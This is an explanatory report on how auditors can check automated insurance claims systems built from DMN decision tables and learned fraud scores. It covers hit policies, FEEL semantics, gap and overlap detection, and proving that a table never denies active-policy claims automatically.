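# Decision tables and learned models in automated claims decisions: what auditors can check

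## Automated claims decisions, decision tables and learned scores

An automated claims decision is a decision that software makes on a request for payment under an insurance policy, a health plan or a public benefit programme. The software pays the claim, denies it, or refers it to a person. Insurers and agencies build these systems from explicit rules and learned models. An explicit rule is one that people write down and can read, such as "pay nothing if the policy has lapsed". A learned model is a function that a training procedure has fitted to past data, and it returns a number such as an estimated probability of fraud.

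Rules of this sort fit well into tables. The Decision Model and Notation (DMN) standard lets an organisation keep its rules in tables and call a learned model from them as a separate function. An auditor can then read the tables even if nobody can read the model, but it is less clear whether the tables are enough to show what the whole system can do to a claimant.

The mixture is already common. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, surveyed health insurers about their use of AI and machine learning. NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) reports that 70% had such systems in production for fraud detection and 62% for claims adjudication, compared with 29% for prior authorization, a plan's approval of treatment before it takes place. Home insurers told NAIC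 (2023) that they used their fraud models mostly to refer claims. About a third of the models they used for claims work were ensembles, which combine many simpler models, and another third were neural networks.

### A claim from submission to outcome

Lemonade sells renters, homeowners, pet and car insurance in the United States and Europe. A customer with renters insurance whose phone is stolen reports the theft in an app to a chatbot called AI Jim. They attach receipts or a police report, record a video explaining what happened, and enter their bank details. In its annual report for 2025, Lemonade writes that the bot takes these first reports without human involvement 96% of the time, and that roughly 55% of claims are automated from start to finish.

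The next steps share a brand name, but some are rules and others are predictions. Checking that the customer has an active policy is a rule, as is checking whether the amount claimed is below the deductible, the part of a loss that the customer bears. A Lemonade spokeswoman made this distinction in *This $5 billion insurance company likes to talk up its AI*, a May 2021 CNN story carried by KTVZ, calling such checks "simple automation".

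The fraud checks are predictions. Lemonade uses facial recognition to flag claims that one person files under several identities, and Lemonade (2021) wrote that human investigators then review those claims. In a 2016 post, the company described algorithms that estimate how severe a claim is and how likely it is to be fraudulent. It wrote that it used them only to decide whether the bot would pay a claim at once or call in a person.

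If the claim goes to a person, software chooses which one based on specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule. That employee sees risk indicators and alerts of suspicious activity next to the claim, along with a coverage determination if the system can produce one. A prediction can therefore still influence the outcome after the referral by influencing the employee who reads it.

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some people with disabilities, separates the two more formally. *CMS Fraud Prevention System Uses Claims Analysis to Address Fraud* (2017), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) processes claims. CMS first runs every claim from a doctor or hospital through "prepayment edits", which check it against Medicare's coverage and payment rules. Most edits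 are fully automatic and deny any claim that fails them. Others send the claim to trained clinicians and coders, who examine it alongside the medical record. Fewer than 1% of claims receive this manual review.

The claim also passes through the Fraud Prevention System before payment. By May 2017 this system ran 24 edits of its own. One denied physician claims that misstated where the service took place, an error that raises the payment. In fiscal year 2016 the system's edits denied nearly 324,000 claims. The system also used predictive models to compare billing patterns and assign risk scores to providers they flagged, such as those who billed for a disproportionate number of services in a single day. Investigators received the results as leads. The scores applied to providers rather than individual claims, and CMS officials told GAO that the agency had no authority to deny a claim automatically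 on risk alone.

A risk score could still lead to a denial through a human investigation, which could end with an edit that automatically denied payments to one named provider. In fiscal 2016, 238 providers were under such edits after investigations that the Fraud Prevention System had started or supported. An edit like this is a plain rule that an auditor could read easily, but it would reveal nothing about the risk score that may have brought the provider to an investigator's attention.

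### Tables, models, scores and constraints

A decision table has columns for inputs and outputs, and each row is an if-then rule. Each input cell holds a test, such as "up to 1,000". A row matches a claim when the claim passes every test in it, and the output cell then gives the result. The format grew out of program specification. In *Decision Tables Make for Better Decisions*, Grad (2016) recalls inventing it at General Electric in the late 1950s to record how engineers designed motor parts, so that a computer could design them too. Orren Evans independently arrived at a similar layout.

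A learned model is a function whose parameters come from fitting to data. Examples include neural networks and boosted-tree models, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. No one chose the individual parameters, and in general no one can find the reason for a decision by reading them.

In its 2021 post, Lemonade gave a different reason for caution, that AI is "non-deterministic" and so should not perform deterministic actions such as rejecting claims. That is not quite right for many fraud models, because a trained boosted-tree model always gives the same claim the same score. The problem is that nobody can tell in advance, by inspecting the model, which claims will score high.

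*Claim Scoring*, a product page from Verisk, a data company that serves insurers, describes a commercial score that comes with reason codes and draws on more than 1.9 billion claims from across the industry. Insurers can add their own expert business rules to it. Some rules are always needed, because a score can't decide a claim until someone chooses a threshold, say 0.8, and what happens to claims above it. Both choices are rules that can be put in a decision table, where an auditor can see them.

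A hard constraint is a condition that must hold for every possible claim. People usually judge a learned model by how often it is right, so a fraud model that is right on 99% of test claims may be a good model, but a system that meets a hard constraint on only 99% of them violates it. Testing can expose a violation, but passing every test proves compliance only if the tests cover every possible input, which is rarely feasible when the inputs include amounts and scores.

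### A four-row table and its constraint

An insurer might decide claims using three inputs: whether the policy is active, the amount claimed in euros, and a learned model's fraud score *s*, which is between 0 and 1.

| Row | Policy active | Amount (euros) | Fraud score *s* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | any | any | deny |
| 2 | yes | up to 1,000 | below 0.8 | pay |
| 3 | yes | up to 1,000 | at least 0.8 | refer |
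| 4 | yes | above 1,000 | any | refer |

A customer with an active policy claims 400 euros for a stolen phone, and the model returns a score of 0.12. The claim matches row 2, so the insurer pays. If the model had returned 0.85, the claim would have matched row 3 and gone to an employee. A claim for 1,800 euros goes to an employee regardless of the score, and the insurer immediately denies a claim on a lapsed policy.

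The insurer has also adopted a hard constraint: the system never denies a claim under an active policy without a person. Write *p* for the policy status, *a* for the amount and *D*(*p*, *a*, *s*) for the outcome that the software reaches on its own. The constraint then reads:

for every permitted *p*, *a* and *s*: if *p* = yes, then *D*(*p*, *a*, *s*) ≠ deny.

The formula allows the employee who receives a referred claim to deny it without considering it carefully. It also allows automatic payment, and it does not protect claimants whose policies have lapsed.

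Americans tend to want more human involvement than this. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, only 5% were open to AI making insurance claim decisions without human review, and almost half wanted AI to play no role in them, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Reject Use of AI for Medical and Coverage Decisions* (2026). Many of those respondents would presumably also dislike row 2, which pays people based on a score, without human review.

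Lemonade's promise never to "let AI auto-reject claims" is weaker in one respect than the example's constraint. The company's spokeswoman told CNN that the chatbot may reject claims on the basis of rules, and she counted the comparison with the deductible among those rules. Under Lemonade's promise, a customer with an active policy who claims less than the deductible could therefore be denied with no person involved, which the example's constraint forbids.

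Medicare's edits also routinely deny claims from people with valid coverage. CMS officials ruled out denial based on risk alone. In the notation above, this means that for a fixed policy status and amount, no change in the score *s* may turn another outcome into a denial. An auditor needs to know which of these conditions an organisation has promised, because a system can satisfy one and violate the other.

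The example is also much simpler than a real policy. It has no deductible and no exclusions, whereas Lemonade's 2016 post mentions a liability policy that excluded injuries caused by certain dog breeds. Each such term would add a column or some rows to the table.

### Three questions for an auditor

Given the table, the constraint and a company that says it follows both, an auditor can ask:

1. Is the table internally sound?
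2. Does the table imply the constraint?
3. Does the running system obey the constraint?

The soundness of a table depends only on the table itself, not on what the insurer has promised. A table is complete if every permitted input matches at least one row. Rows overlap if the same input matches more than one of them. This is harmless if the rows give the same decision, but a problem if one leads to payment and another to referral.

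Decision tables were invented partly because of worry about gaps. Grad recalls that with flow charts, his team could not be sure they had covered every combination of conditions that a future order might bring. His own example is a credit table with three yes-or-no conditions, which make eight combinations. The first rule approves any order within the customer's credit limit, which covers four combinations. The second approves an order over the limit if the customer has paid reliably, which covers two more. The third approves any remaining order that has special clearance, and the fourth returns the rest to the sales department. These last two rules cover one combination each, so the table covers all eight exactly once.

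Counting does not work directly on the insurer's table, because amounts and scores can take too many values to list. Errors tend to occur at the boundaries. If row 2 read "up to 0.8", a small claim scoring exactly 0.8 would match both row 2 and row 3, which have different outcomes. If row 3 read "above 0.8" and row 2 stayed as it is, the same claim would match no row.

A table can pass a check for gaps and overlaps and still violate the constraint. If the outcome in row 4 changes from "refer" to "deny", every claim still matches the same rows, so the check returns the same result. But every customer with an active policy and a claim above 1,000 euros now gets an automatic denial. To catch this, the auditor has to compare the table with the constraint, which requires some assumption about the score *s*. The auditor might try to analyse the model to work out which scores it really produces,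 or assume only that *s* lies between 0 and 1 and see whether a proof goes through.

Whether the running system obeys the constraint depends partly on the computers and people involved. The production server may hold last year's version of the table. Another program may screen claims before they reach the table and reject some. The policy database may list a policy as lapsed when the customer has paid, so that row 1 denies a claim the constraint was meant to protect, even though the table worked as written. The model may time out and return no score. An employee who clears several hundred referrals a day by accepting the suggested outcome provides little human review.

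Lemonade's public statements illustrate how little an outsider can determine from a company's descriptions. In 2016 the company wrote that its bot either paid a claim or called in a person. In its 2020 stock market filing, quoted in the CNN story, it wrote that the bot resolved about a third of cases, "paying the claimant or declining the claim without human intervention". In 2021 it wrote that AI had never automatically rejected a claim, and its spokeswoman explained that AI Jim was a "branded term" and that not everything under the name used AI. In its annual report for 2025, the company again wrote that the bot often pays or declines claims within seconds.

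These statements may all be true if rules produced every automatic denial and the 2016 post described an earlier design. To find out, an auditor would need the rules in force on a given date, a list of every point at which the software calls a learned model, and a log of declined claims showing which rule or employee declined each one.

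## The DMN standard: rules in tables, learned models as called functions

The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium of software vendors, user companies, government agencies and universities, maintains DMN. It adopted version 1.0 in September 2015. Version 1.6 became the formal standard in September 2026, and a beta of version 1.7 came out the same month, according to OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2026). Organisations must follow the formal version to claim compliance.

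DMN has two levels. The requirements level is a diagram of the decisions and what each one depends on. The logic level holds the tables, formulas and function calls that produce the results. An organisation can use either level without the other, so some DMN models contain only the diagram.

### The requirements diagram

OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2024), version 1.5, defines a decision as the act of determining an output from inputs using some logic. A DMN diagram shows each decision as a rectangle. The insurer with the four-row table would draw one rectangle for the claim's outcome and another for its fraud score. The policy record and the claim are input data, drawn as ovals.

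A business knowledge model is a reusable function that decisions can call. It is drawn as a rectangle with two clipped corners and may contain a decision table, a formula or a learned model. A knowledge source, drawn with one wavy side, represents an authority for the logic, such as a statute, an ombudsman, a policy booklet or the manager responsible for the rules.

Solid arrows show data going into decisions. They must not form a loop, so software can always evaluate the decisions in order. Dashed arrows run from a function to the decision that calls it, and dashed lines with a round head run from a knowledge source to whatever it governs.

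Knowledge sources attach to a whole decision or function, not to a single row. For an auditor to trace a denial back to the relevant section of a statute, the insurer would have to cite that section in an annotation column of the table. Knowledge sources also have "no execution semantics", in OMG's words, so if the insurer draws a line from a statute to a table that contradicts it, the software still runs the table.

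The solid arrows can mislead too. If the diagram shows that a decision calls a function, the logic must contain that call, but the standard has no such rule for data, as McCreath pointed out in *DRG requirements only state am unused knowledge requirement is illegal*. The insurer's diagram could show policy status flowing into the outcome even if no row tests it. A diagram may also leave out some of the decisions, so an auditor should ask for the complete graph.

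### Tables and hit policies

A DMN table usually has one rule per row, although rules can run down columns instead. Each input column has an expression as its heading, often just a name, and may list the values the designer expects. A double line separates inputs from outputs, and a dash in an input cell means any value matches. A letter in the corner gives the hit policy.

These two rows overlap:

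| Row | Amount (euros) | Fraud score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 1,000 | - | pay |
| 2 | - | at least 0.8 | refer |

A claim for 400 euros with a score of 0.85 matches both. What happens to it depends on the hit policy:

| Hit policy | How it treats overlapping rows | Result for this claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unique (U), the default | forbids them | none, because the table is invalid |
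| Any (A) | allows them if their outputs agree | undefined, because the outputs differ |
| Priority (P) | returns the output that ranks highest in a separate list | refer, if the list puts "refer" above "pay" |
| First (F) | returns the topmost matching row | pay |
| Output order (O) | returns all outputs, ranked by the separate list | refer, pay |
| Rule order (R) | returns all outputs in row order | pay, refer |
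| Collect (C) | returns all outputs in arbitrary order | pay and refer |

The Any policy would work if row 1 instead referred claims above 1,000 euros. A claim for 1,800 euros with a score of 0.85 would then match both rows, and both would refer it. The Collect policy can also combine numbers. If row 1 gave 2 risk points and row 2 gave 3, the table could return their sum (5), the minimum (2), the maximum (3) or the count of matching rows (2).

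Priority and First both settle conflicts between rows, but First makes the order of the rows part of the logic. If someone swaps the two rows above, the claim goes from "pay" to "refer" even though no cell has changed. In a long First table, row 7 applies only if none of rows 1 to 6 matched. OMG describes such tables as common but not good practice, because they are "hard to validate manually". In a Unique table, an auditor can read each row on its own.

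### S-FEEL and full FEEL

The cells need a language that software can evaluate. DMN's default is FEEL (Friendly Enough Expression Language), which has a simpler subset called S-FEEL. S-FEEL covers arithmetic, comparisons, dates and ranges such as `[590..610]`, where square brackets include the endpoints and round brackets exclude them. Full FEEL adds if-then-else expressions, loops over lists, tests such as "every item satisfies this condition", and user-defined functions.

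Table cells written in S-FEEL mostly contain ranges and lists of values, which software can compare to find gaps and overlaps. But OMG writes that "few if any complete decision models" fit within S-FEEL. A single table often fits, but at least one other decision in the model usually needs full FEEL. An insurer might use a loop to add up a customer's claims over the past year and then test the total in a simple table. Checking the table would not reveal a mistake in the loop.

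DMN has three conformance levels for software. Level 1 tools must support the diagrams and tables but need not interpret the cells' contents, which can be plain English. Level 2 tools must also run S-FEEL, and Level 3 tools must run full FEEL. If a company says it uses DMN, an auditor should therefore ask whether the tables decide claims or only document a program written in another language.

At Level 3, the standard guarantees that a FEEL expression has no side effects and has the same meaning in every conformant tool, as long as it does not call an externally defined function. Learned models are called through such functions, so the guarantee does not cover expressions that use them.

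### A result for every possible input

For full automation, OMG requires logic that gives a result for "any possible set of values of the input data". It adds that partial automation is more common. An automated step may refer some cases to a person. The logic of that step must still be complete, but nobody has to specify how the person decides. The four-row table is complete in this sense because "refer" counts as a result.

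In the two-row table above, a claim for 1,800 euros with a score of 0.12 matches neither row. The designer could fix this with a default output, which the table returns when no row matches, but an auditor should check what the default is. A default of "deny" would cover this claim but break the insurer's constraint.

Completeness also depends on which values the designer expects. If the table lists 0 to 1 as the expected range of scores, it can count as complete without a row for −1, which a faulty scoring program might return.

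Missing data is harder to handle because FEEL uses a special value, null, for both missing data and errors. Comparing the text "a" with the number 1, for example, gives null instead of false. OMG's *Decision Model and Notation 1.6 RTF*, the issue list of the task force that revised the standard, records two responses in version 1.6, a strict mode for handling errors and a dialect called B-FEEL in which null means only that data is missing. The older lenient mode remains the default.

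These settings can change a decision. The sum of 1, null and 3 is null in FEEL but 4 in B-FEEL. So if one of a customer's past claims has no amount on file, the insurer's total is null in FEEL, but in B-FEEL it silently leaves that claim out.

OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* still leaves some cases unsettled, and its current issue list contains 75 unresolved entries. In September 2026 Octavian Patrascoiu of Goldman Sachs asked what should happen when a table cell wrongly compares a number with text. The software could treat the test as null and try the next rule, or it could abandon the table. Suppose a table with the First hit policy has this mistake in a row that refers suspicious claims, followed by a row that pays everything else. The insurer pays the suspicious claim if the software tries the next rule, but the table returns null if the software abandons it.

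Patrascoiu had also asked, in December 2025, what happens when a required input is missing. This would occur if the insurer treated the fraud model's score as input data and the model timed out. Until OMG settles the question, an auditor has to find out by running the insurer's software with the score left blank.

### Can business readers understand the tables?

The DMN 1.5 specification sets a goal of making the notation "readily understandable by all business users." OMG's 2026 page describes the notation as already simple enough for all business stakeholders.

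In an example in the DMN 1.5 text, a lender uses a Unique table with twelve rows to rate loan applicants as high, medium or low risk. The inputs are whether the applicant is an existing customer, an application risk score and a credit score. Looking up one applicant is easy. An existing customer with a risk score of 95 and a credit score of 585 matches row 1, where the rating is "HIGH".

A new customer with the same two scores matches row 8, where the output is "MEDIUM". Rating the existing customer as the greater risk seems odd but may be deliberate, and the table doesn't show whether it is a mistake. A reader who checks one applicant at a time would never notice the difference.

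Readers can also misread the language inside the cells. In FEEL, `-4 ** 2` equals 16, whereas the usual mathematical convention gives −16, so OMG recommends adding parentheses. Simon Ringuette of Trisotech, which sells DMN software, complained in September 2026 that FEEL's text-replacement function requires regular expressions, a pattern notation that confuses business users. Specialists make mistakes too. The DMN 1.5 text defines a number as inside an open S-FEEL range if it is greater than the first endpoint and less than that same endpoint, which is impossible. The second condition should refer to the other endpoint.

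Silver (2019), in *DMN, Meet Machine Learning*, a post on Trisotech's blog, gives an example of how reading a learned model as a table can help improve it. Silver trained a decision tree to predict which customers would leave a phone company and converted it into a table with 21 rules. After reading the table, Silver decided that the customer's state made little sense as a factor and that several separate charges should be combined into one total. A new tree with these changes needed only 10 rules and correctly predicted seven more of the 194 test customers. Silver is an expert, though, and this was a single small test.

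OMG's claim seems fair for looking up a case in a short Unique table. It is much weaker for First tables and for the formulas that prepare a table's inputs. This is a problem for auditors because a mistake in either can affect many claims decisions at once.

### Learned models as functions

A business knowledge model can hold anything that takes inputs and returns an output. A box in its definition shows the kind of function, which in version 1.5 can be FEEL, Java or PMML, an XML format for trained models. For a PMML function, the DMN file names the PMML document and the model inside it, and a decision calls that model with the required inputs. Silver recommends putting the opaque model at the bottom of the diagram and a readable table above it.

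PMML suits some kinds of model better than others. In 2023, James Taylor of Decision Management Solutions asked OMG to support ONNX, which handles neural networks better. The task force agreed (Taylor, 2023, *Allow ONNX as well as PMML functions*), and DMN 1.6 treats ONNX as another kind of function.

A few months later, *External Function Definitions should be optional* (Taylor, 2024) argued that it was unreasonable to make every conformant tool support Java, PMML and ONNX. The task force made all three optional. A tool can now conform fully to Level 3 and run every table, but not the model that supplies the tables' scores. An auditor who wants to replay old claims on independent software first has to check that it can run the model.

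Many insurers buy a score from a company such as Verisk instead of holding the model themselves, and may fetch it over a network. Taylor (2022), in *Functions cannot invoke external services*, asked for DMN functions that could do this, provided that the service kept no state between calls and had no side effects. The 1.6 task force deferred the request to version 1.7, and in June 2026 it was still open with the task force for version 1.8. Taylor (2023), in *No binding to Python functions*, asked for DMN to support Python, the language that most machine learning developers use. OMG has deferred that request to 1.8 as well.

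For now, an insurer that buys its scores could hide the network call inside a Java function or treat the score as input data. The second option removes the model from the diagram. The fraud score is then drawn as an oval, like the amount claimed, and nothing in the notation shows that it is a prediction rather than a fact from the claim file.

### A disputed card charge

Drools, an open-source rule engine, comes with an example in which a bank decides whether to refund a disputed card charge automatically. Apache KIE's *Pragmatic AI*, part of the project's documentation, presents the example, and the first version uses no machine learning. Joe, a customer of the fictional Fortress Bank, finds a charge of $44.50 that should have been $4.50. One table scores him as a cardholder, using his age, card status and number of past disputes, and another scores the dispute, using his card status and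 the amount. Joe gets 2 points from the first table and 1 from the second. The bank automatically refunds charges when the total is below 5, so Joe gets his money back.

The bank then replaces both tables with learned PMML models. Apache KIE writes, without giving figures, that these are more accurate, and that DMN still enforces the bank's policy. DMN does still enforce the threshold, but the tables also contained policy, including how much a past dispute should count against a customer, and that policy is now inside the models.

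Red Hat's *Credit card fraud dispute use case* has a smaller version with the complete model file, so it is possible to follow a dispute all the way through:

1. The system receives the transaction, consisting of an amount and a cardholder identifier, along with a risk threshold.
2. A decision called "Transaction Dispute Risk" calls the function "Risk Predictor". It passes the amount as `amount` and the cardholder identifier as `holder_index`.
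3. The function runs a PMML decision tree with 65 nodes, trained on 600 records, and returns a risk from 1 to 5.
4. A decision called "Can be automatically processed?" returns true if the risk is below the threshold.

The last step is a one-line formula in Red Hat's version, but it could just as well be a table with two rows, one for risks below the threshold and one for the rest. Red Hat supplies four tests, all for cardholder 1234. Following the tree by hand gives the risk in each case:

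| Threshold | Amount | Risk from the tree | Processed automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4 | no |
| 4 | 180 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

All four results match what Red Hat expects, but the example has a flaw. The tree splits `holder_index` at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so the training data probably used a few small values, such as 0 to 3, for categories of cardholder. The DMN model instead passes in an identifier such as 1234. Every cardholder whose identifier is 3 or higher falls on the same side of every `holder_index` split, so their risk depends only on the amount. It is 1 for amounts up to 99.94, 2 up to 199.14, and 4 above that.

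The tree can return 5 only when `holder_index` is 1.5 or less. With a threshold of 5, the system therefore automatically processes every dispute from almost every cardholder, whatever the amount. A bank manager who reads the formula would reasonably expect it to hold back the riskiest disputes.

An auditor could spot a clue in the DMN file, where a field called `cardholder_identifier` feeds a parameter called `holder_index`. To confirm the problem, the auditor would have to open the PMML file and follow the tree's branches. That is manageable for one tree with 65 nodes but would be far harder for a neural network in ONNX.

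### What the diagram leaves out

In Red Hat's example, the diagram correctly shows an auditor where the learned model sits, which data it uses and which decision uses its result. DMN does not specify how the model produces the score. OMG suggests that a knowledge source can represent the modelling process behind a function, but leaves the details to implementers.

Taylor (2024), in *Knowledge Sources are not fit for ML or AI purposes*, asked for structured templates to record details such as how a model was trained and how its data was distributed. According to Taylor's original request, the 1.6 task force deferred this because there seemed to be too little interest. In September 2026, OMG deferred it again, to version 1.8.

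The diagram also doesn't show when a model has changed. Apache KIE notes that a retrained model can be saved to the existing PMML file. In DMN 1.5, the standard attributes of an import are its name, type, location and namespace, and none of these has to change when the file's contents do. The bank could retrain its model every week while the diagram, the tables and the threshold stayed the same. As well as the DMN file, an auditor needs a dated copy of each model, or at least a checksum for each version.

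Auditors also need logs from outside the standard. OMG suggests using rule annotations for auditing but provides no standard way to retrieve matched rules' annotations. A request to let DMN models include test cases has been open since version 1.1.

An auditor can still establish some things without looking inside the model. According to Red Hat's model file, the risk is always a whole number from 1 to 5. If so, a threshold of 1 sends every dispute to a person and a threshold of 6 sends none, whatever scores the tree gives. For thresholds from 2 to 5, the auditor cannot tell from this range alone which disputes the bank will process automatically.

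## Checking a table mechanically: the lending experiment

An auditor can check the insurer's four-row table for gaps by reading it, but checking 1,500 rows reliably takes software. In *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (2016), Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues gave DMN tables a precise logical meaning, wrote algorithms that find gaps and overlaps, and timed them on tables made from loan data. They worked with S-FEEL cells and did not consider tables that call a learned model. But their logic extends easily to a table that uses a model's score, and it is enough to prove the insurer's constraint.

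### What a row means

Write *x* for all the inputs of a claim together, and *T*ᵣ(*x*) for the statement that *x* passes every test in row *r*. For row 3 of the insurer's table, this is:

*T*₃(*p*, *a*, *s*) = (*p* = yes) and (0 ≤ *a* ≤ 1,000) and (0.8 ≤ *s* ≤ 1).

The cell contains only "at least 0.8". The upper limit of 1 comes from the range of permitted scores, which Calvanese and colleagues include in the meaning of every cell. A cell that required a score above 2 could never match, so under their definition it makes the table incorrect.

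The whole row is an implication: if *T*₃ is true, the output is "refer". The properties an auditor cares about then become short formulas.

| Property | Formula |
|---|---|
| The table is complete | for every permitted *x*, *T*ᵣ(*x*) is true for at least one row *r* |
| The rows suit the Unique policy | for every permitted *x* and any two different rows *q* and *r*, *T*_q(*x*) and *T*ᵣ(*x*) are not both true |
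| The rows suit the Any policy | if *T*_q(*x*) and *T*ᵣ(*x*) are both true, rows *q* and *r* have the same output |
| Row *r* masks row *q* | *r* has higher priority than *q*, and for every permitted *x*, *T*_q(*x*) implies *T*ᵣ(*x*) |

A masked row never affects a decision. Suppose a First table has a row that pays all claims up to 1,000 euros and, below it, a row that refers claims up to 500 euros that score at least 0.8. Every claim that matches the lower row also matches the upper one, so the insurer pays it.

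The masking formula compares two rows at a time, so it misses some dead rows. For example, a First table might pay claims up to 1,000 euros in row 1, deny claims above 1,000 euros in row 2, and refer claims scoring at least 0.8 in row 3. Row 3 looks like a safeguard but never takes effect, because rows 1 and 2 together cover every amount. Neither of them covers row 3 alone, so the formula doesn't count it as masked. An auditor should find out whether a checking tool compares each row with all the rows above it together.

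### Rows as boxes

An S-FEEL cell compares one input with fixed values, so each numerical cell covers a range on one axis. A row with two inputs is a rectangle, and a row with three is a box. Inputs that are not numbers can also have an axis. For policy status, "no" could cover the range from 0 up to 1 and "yes" the range from 1 up to 2. Rows overlap if their boxes do, and a gap is any space that no box fills.

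Calvanese and colleagues illustrate this with a small table that grades loans from very good (VG) to poor (P). The table is marked Unique and complete, but some inputs match more than one rule and others match none.

| Row | Annual income | Loan size | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 1,000 | 0 to 1,000 | VG |
| B | 250 to 750 | 4,000 to 5,000 | G |
| C | 500 to 1,500 | 500 to 3,000 | F |
| D | 2,000 to 2,500 | 0 to 2,000 | P |

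To find overlaps, the software sweeps an imaginary line along the income axis and keeps a list of the rows that the line crosses:

1. It sorts the ends of the income ranges: A starts at 0, B at 250 and C at 500. Then B ends at 750, A at 1,000 and C at 1,500. D runs from 2,000 to 2,500.
2. The line moves up from 0. The software adds each row to the list where its range starts, so by 500 the list contains A, B and C.
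3. At 750, B's range ends. Before removing B, the software sweeps the loan axis for the three rows on the list.
4. On the loan axis, A ends at 1,000 while C is still open. There are no more columns to check, so A and C overlap. B starts at 4,000, after both have ended, and overlaps neither.
5. The software removes B and continues along the income axis. It finds A and C again at 1,000 but does not report them twice. D overlaps nothing.

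An applicant with an income of 800 who wants to borrow 800 would therefore get both "very good" and "fair". If the table has more columns, the software repeats step 3 for each one.

The search for gaps uses the same stops. The set of active rows stays the same between neighbouring stops, so the software only has to find the loan sizes those rows don't cover.

| Income between | Active rows | Loan sizes with no row |
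|---|---|---|
| 0 and 250 | A | above 1,000 |
| 250 and 500 | A, B | 1,000 to 4,000; above 5,000 |
| 500 and 750 | A, B, C | 3,000 to 4,000; above 5,000 |
| 750 and 1,000 | A, C | above 3,000 |
| 1,000 and 1,500 | C | below 500; above 3,000 |
| 1,500 and 2,000 | none | all |
| 2,000 and 2,500 | D | above 2,000 |
| above 2,500 | none | all |

The software merges neighbouring gaps that match in all the other columns. It combines the gaps above 5,000 in the second and third lines into one, and does the same for the gaps above 3,000 in the fourth and fifth lines, which leaves nine gaps.

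Older tools could not do this directly. The designer first had to split every numerical column into non-overlapping ranges, which in the worst case makes the table exponentially larger. Another option is a general-purpose solver such as Z3, which searches for values that make a formula true. Calvanese and colleagues object that a solver returns yes or no and does not list the gaps and overlaps. This is a drawback for someone repairing a table, but it matters less to an auditor testing one constraint, because these solvers can also return an example, and one violating claim is enough to show that the table breaks the constraint.

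### The lending experiment

To test the algorithms on larger tables, Calvanese and colleagues used data on 235,629 loans that LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, issued in 2013 and 2014. Each loan had a credit grade from A to G. The researchers trained decision trees to predict the grade from details such as the loan's amount, its purpose and the borrower's income. They then turned each path through a tree into a table row, producing nine tables with roughly 500, 1,000 or 1,500 rows and 3, 5 or 7 input columns.

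A decision tree sends every case down exactly one path, so these tables had no gaps or overlaps at first. To create overlaps, the researchers picked 10% of the rows and widened one random cell in each, for example from 3–6 to 2–7. To create gaps, they picked 10% of the rows and shrank a cell. They ran the checks on one core of a 2.2 GHz laptop processor and averaged the times over five runs.

| Inputs | Rows | Time for overlaps (s) | Time for gaps (s) | Overlaps reported | Same, Signavio style | Gaps reported | Same, Signavio style |
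|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 499 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 131 | 1,226 | 117 | 668 |
| 3 | 998 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 447 | 10,920 | 330 | 2,655 |
| 3 | 1,492 | 24.5 | 1.7 | 812 | 23,115 | 726 | 5,386 |
| 5 | 505 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 110 | 679 | 136 | 563 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 225 | 3,692 | 254 | 2,022 |
| 5 | 1,506 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 378 | 8,921 | 462 | 4,832 |
| 7 | 502 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 139 | 23,175 | 134 | 5,201 |
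| 7 | 1,019 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 227 | 22,002 | 322 | 18,076 |
| 7 | 1,496 | 30.7 | 18.3 | 371 | 62,217 | 518 | 43,552 |

The slowest check took 31 seconds, so an insurer could run one whenever someone edits a table of this size. But with three inputs, tripling the number of rows made the search for overlaps about 80 times slower. A table that reproduces a learned model can need many more rows, and nine tables are too few to predict how long the checks would take on a table that large.

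Oddly, overlaps took longer to find in tables with three inputs than in tables with five. The three-input tables did contain more overlaps. Calvanese and colleagues attribute this to the five-input tables having a smaller share of categorical columns. But by their own description that share was larger, at two in five compared with one in three, so the cause is unclear.

One mistake can produce several reports, because a widened row can overlap several of its neighbours. In the smallest table, the researchers widened about 50 rows and the software reported 131 overlaps.

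When three rows of a table overlap in the same region, Signavio's DMN editor reports the three together and also each of the three pairs, sometimes repeatedly. Calvanese and colleagues report only the largest sets. For the biggest seven-input table, their method reported 371 overlaps, few enough for an auditor to work through, compared with 62,217 for Signavio's method. The researchers wrote algorithms to reproduce the editor's output rather than running the editor on these tables, so the comparison is about how many messages the same faults produce and does not suggest that the editor misses any.

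The paper also doesn't report whether every injected fault appeared in the results, and random changes to cells may not resemble the mistakes people make. Corea, Kampik and Delfmann looked for errors in 5,668 DMN models that people had drawn in Signavio's software and found an issue in 36.1% of them. Missing rules were common. The dataset's full name is SAP Signavio Academic Models, so students probably drew many of the models, and an insurer's production tables may well be better.

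### Proving the constraint without the model

The insurer's constraint is that for every permitted *p*, *a* and *s*, if *p* = yes, then *D*(*p*, *a*, *s*) ≠ deny. The proof is short:

1. Suppose *p* = yes. Row 1 requires *p* = no, so it does not match.
2. If the amount is up to 1,000 euros, row 2 matches when *s* is below 0.8 and row 3 matches when *s* is at least 0.8. If the amount is higher, row 4 matches. Exactly one of these rows therefore decides the claim.
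3. Their outputs are "pay", "refer" and "refer". None of them is "deny".

The score *s* appears only in step 2, where the proof treats it as a free variable and assumes only that it lies between 0 and 1. The constraint therefore holds for any score in that range that the model returns. It would still hold if the insurer retrained the model, replaced it with a neural network or even drew scores at random from the same range.

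Software can reach the same result by searching for a counterexample. For each row that denies claims, it checks whether the row's box contains any point with an active policy. Only row 1 denies claims, and its box contains only lapsed policies, so there is no counterexample. In a Unique table, this takes one comparison per denying row, which is far less work than looking for gaps.

An auditor can also use the table to list the possible outcomes for each kind of claim across all model scores. A claim on a lapsed policy is always denied, and a claim above 1,000 euros on an active policy is always referred. The score can change the outcome only for smaller claims on active policies, which are either paid or referred.

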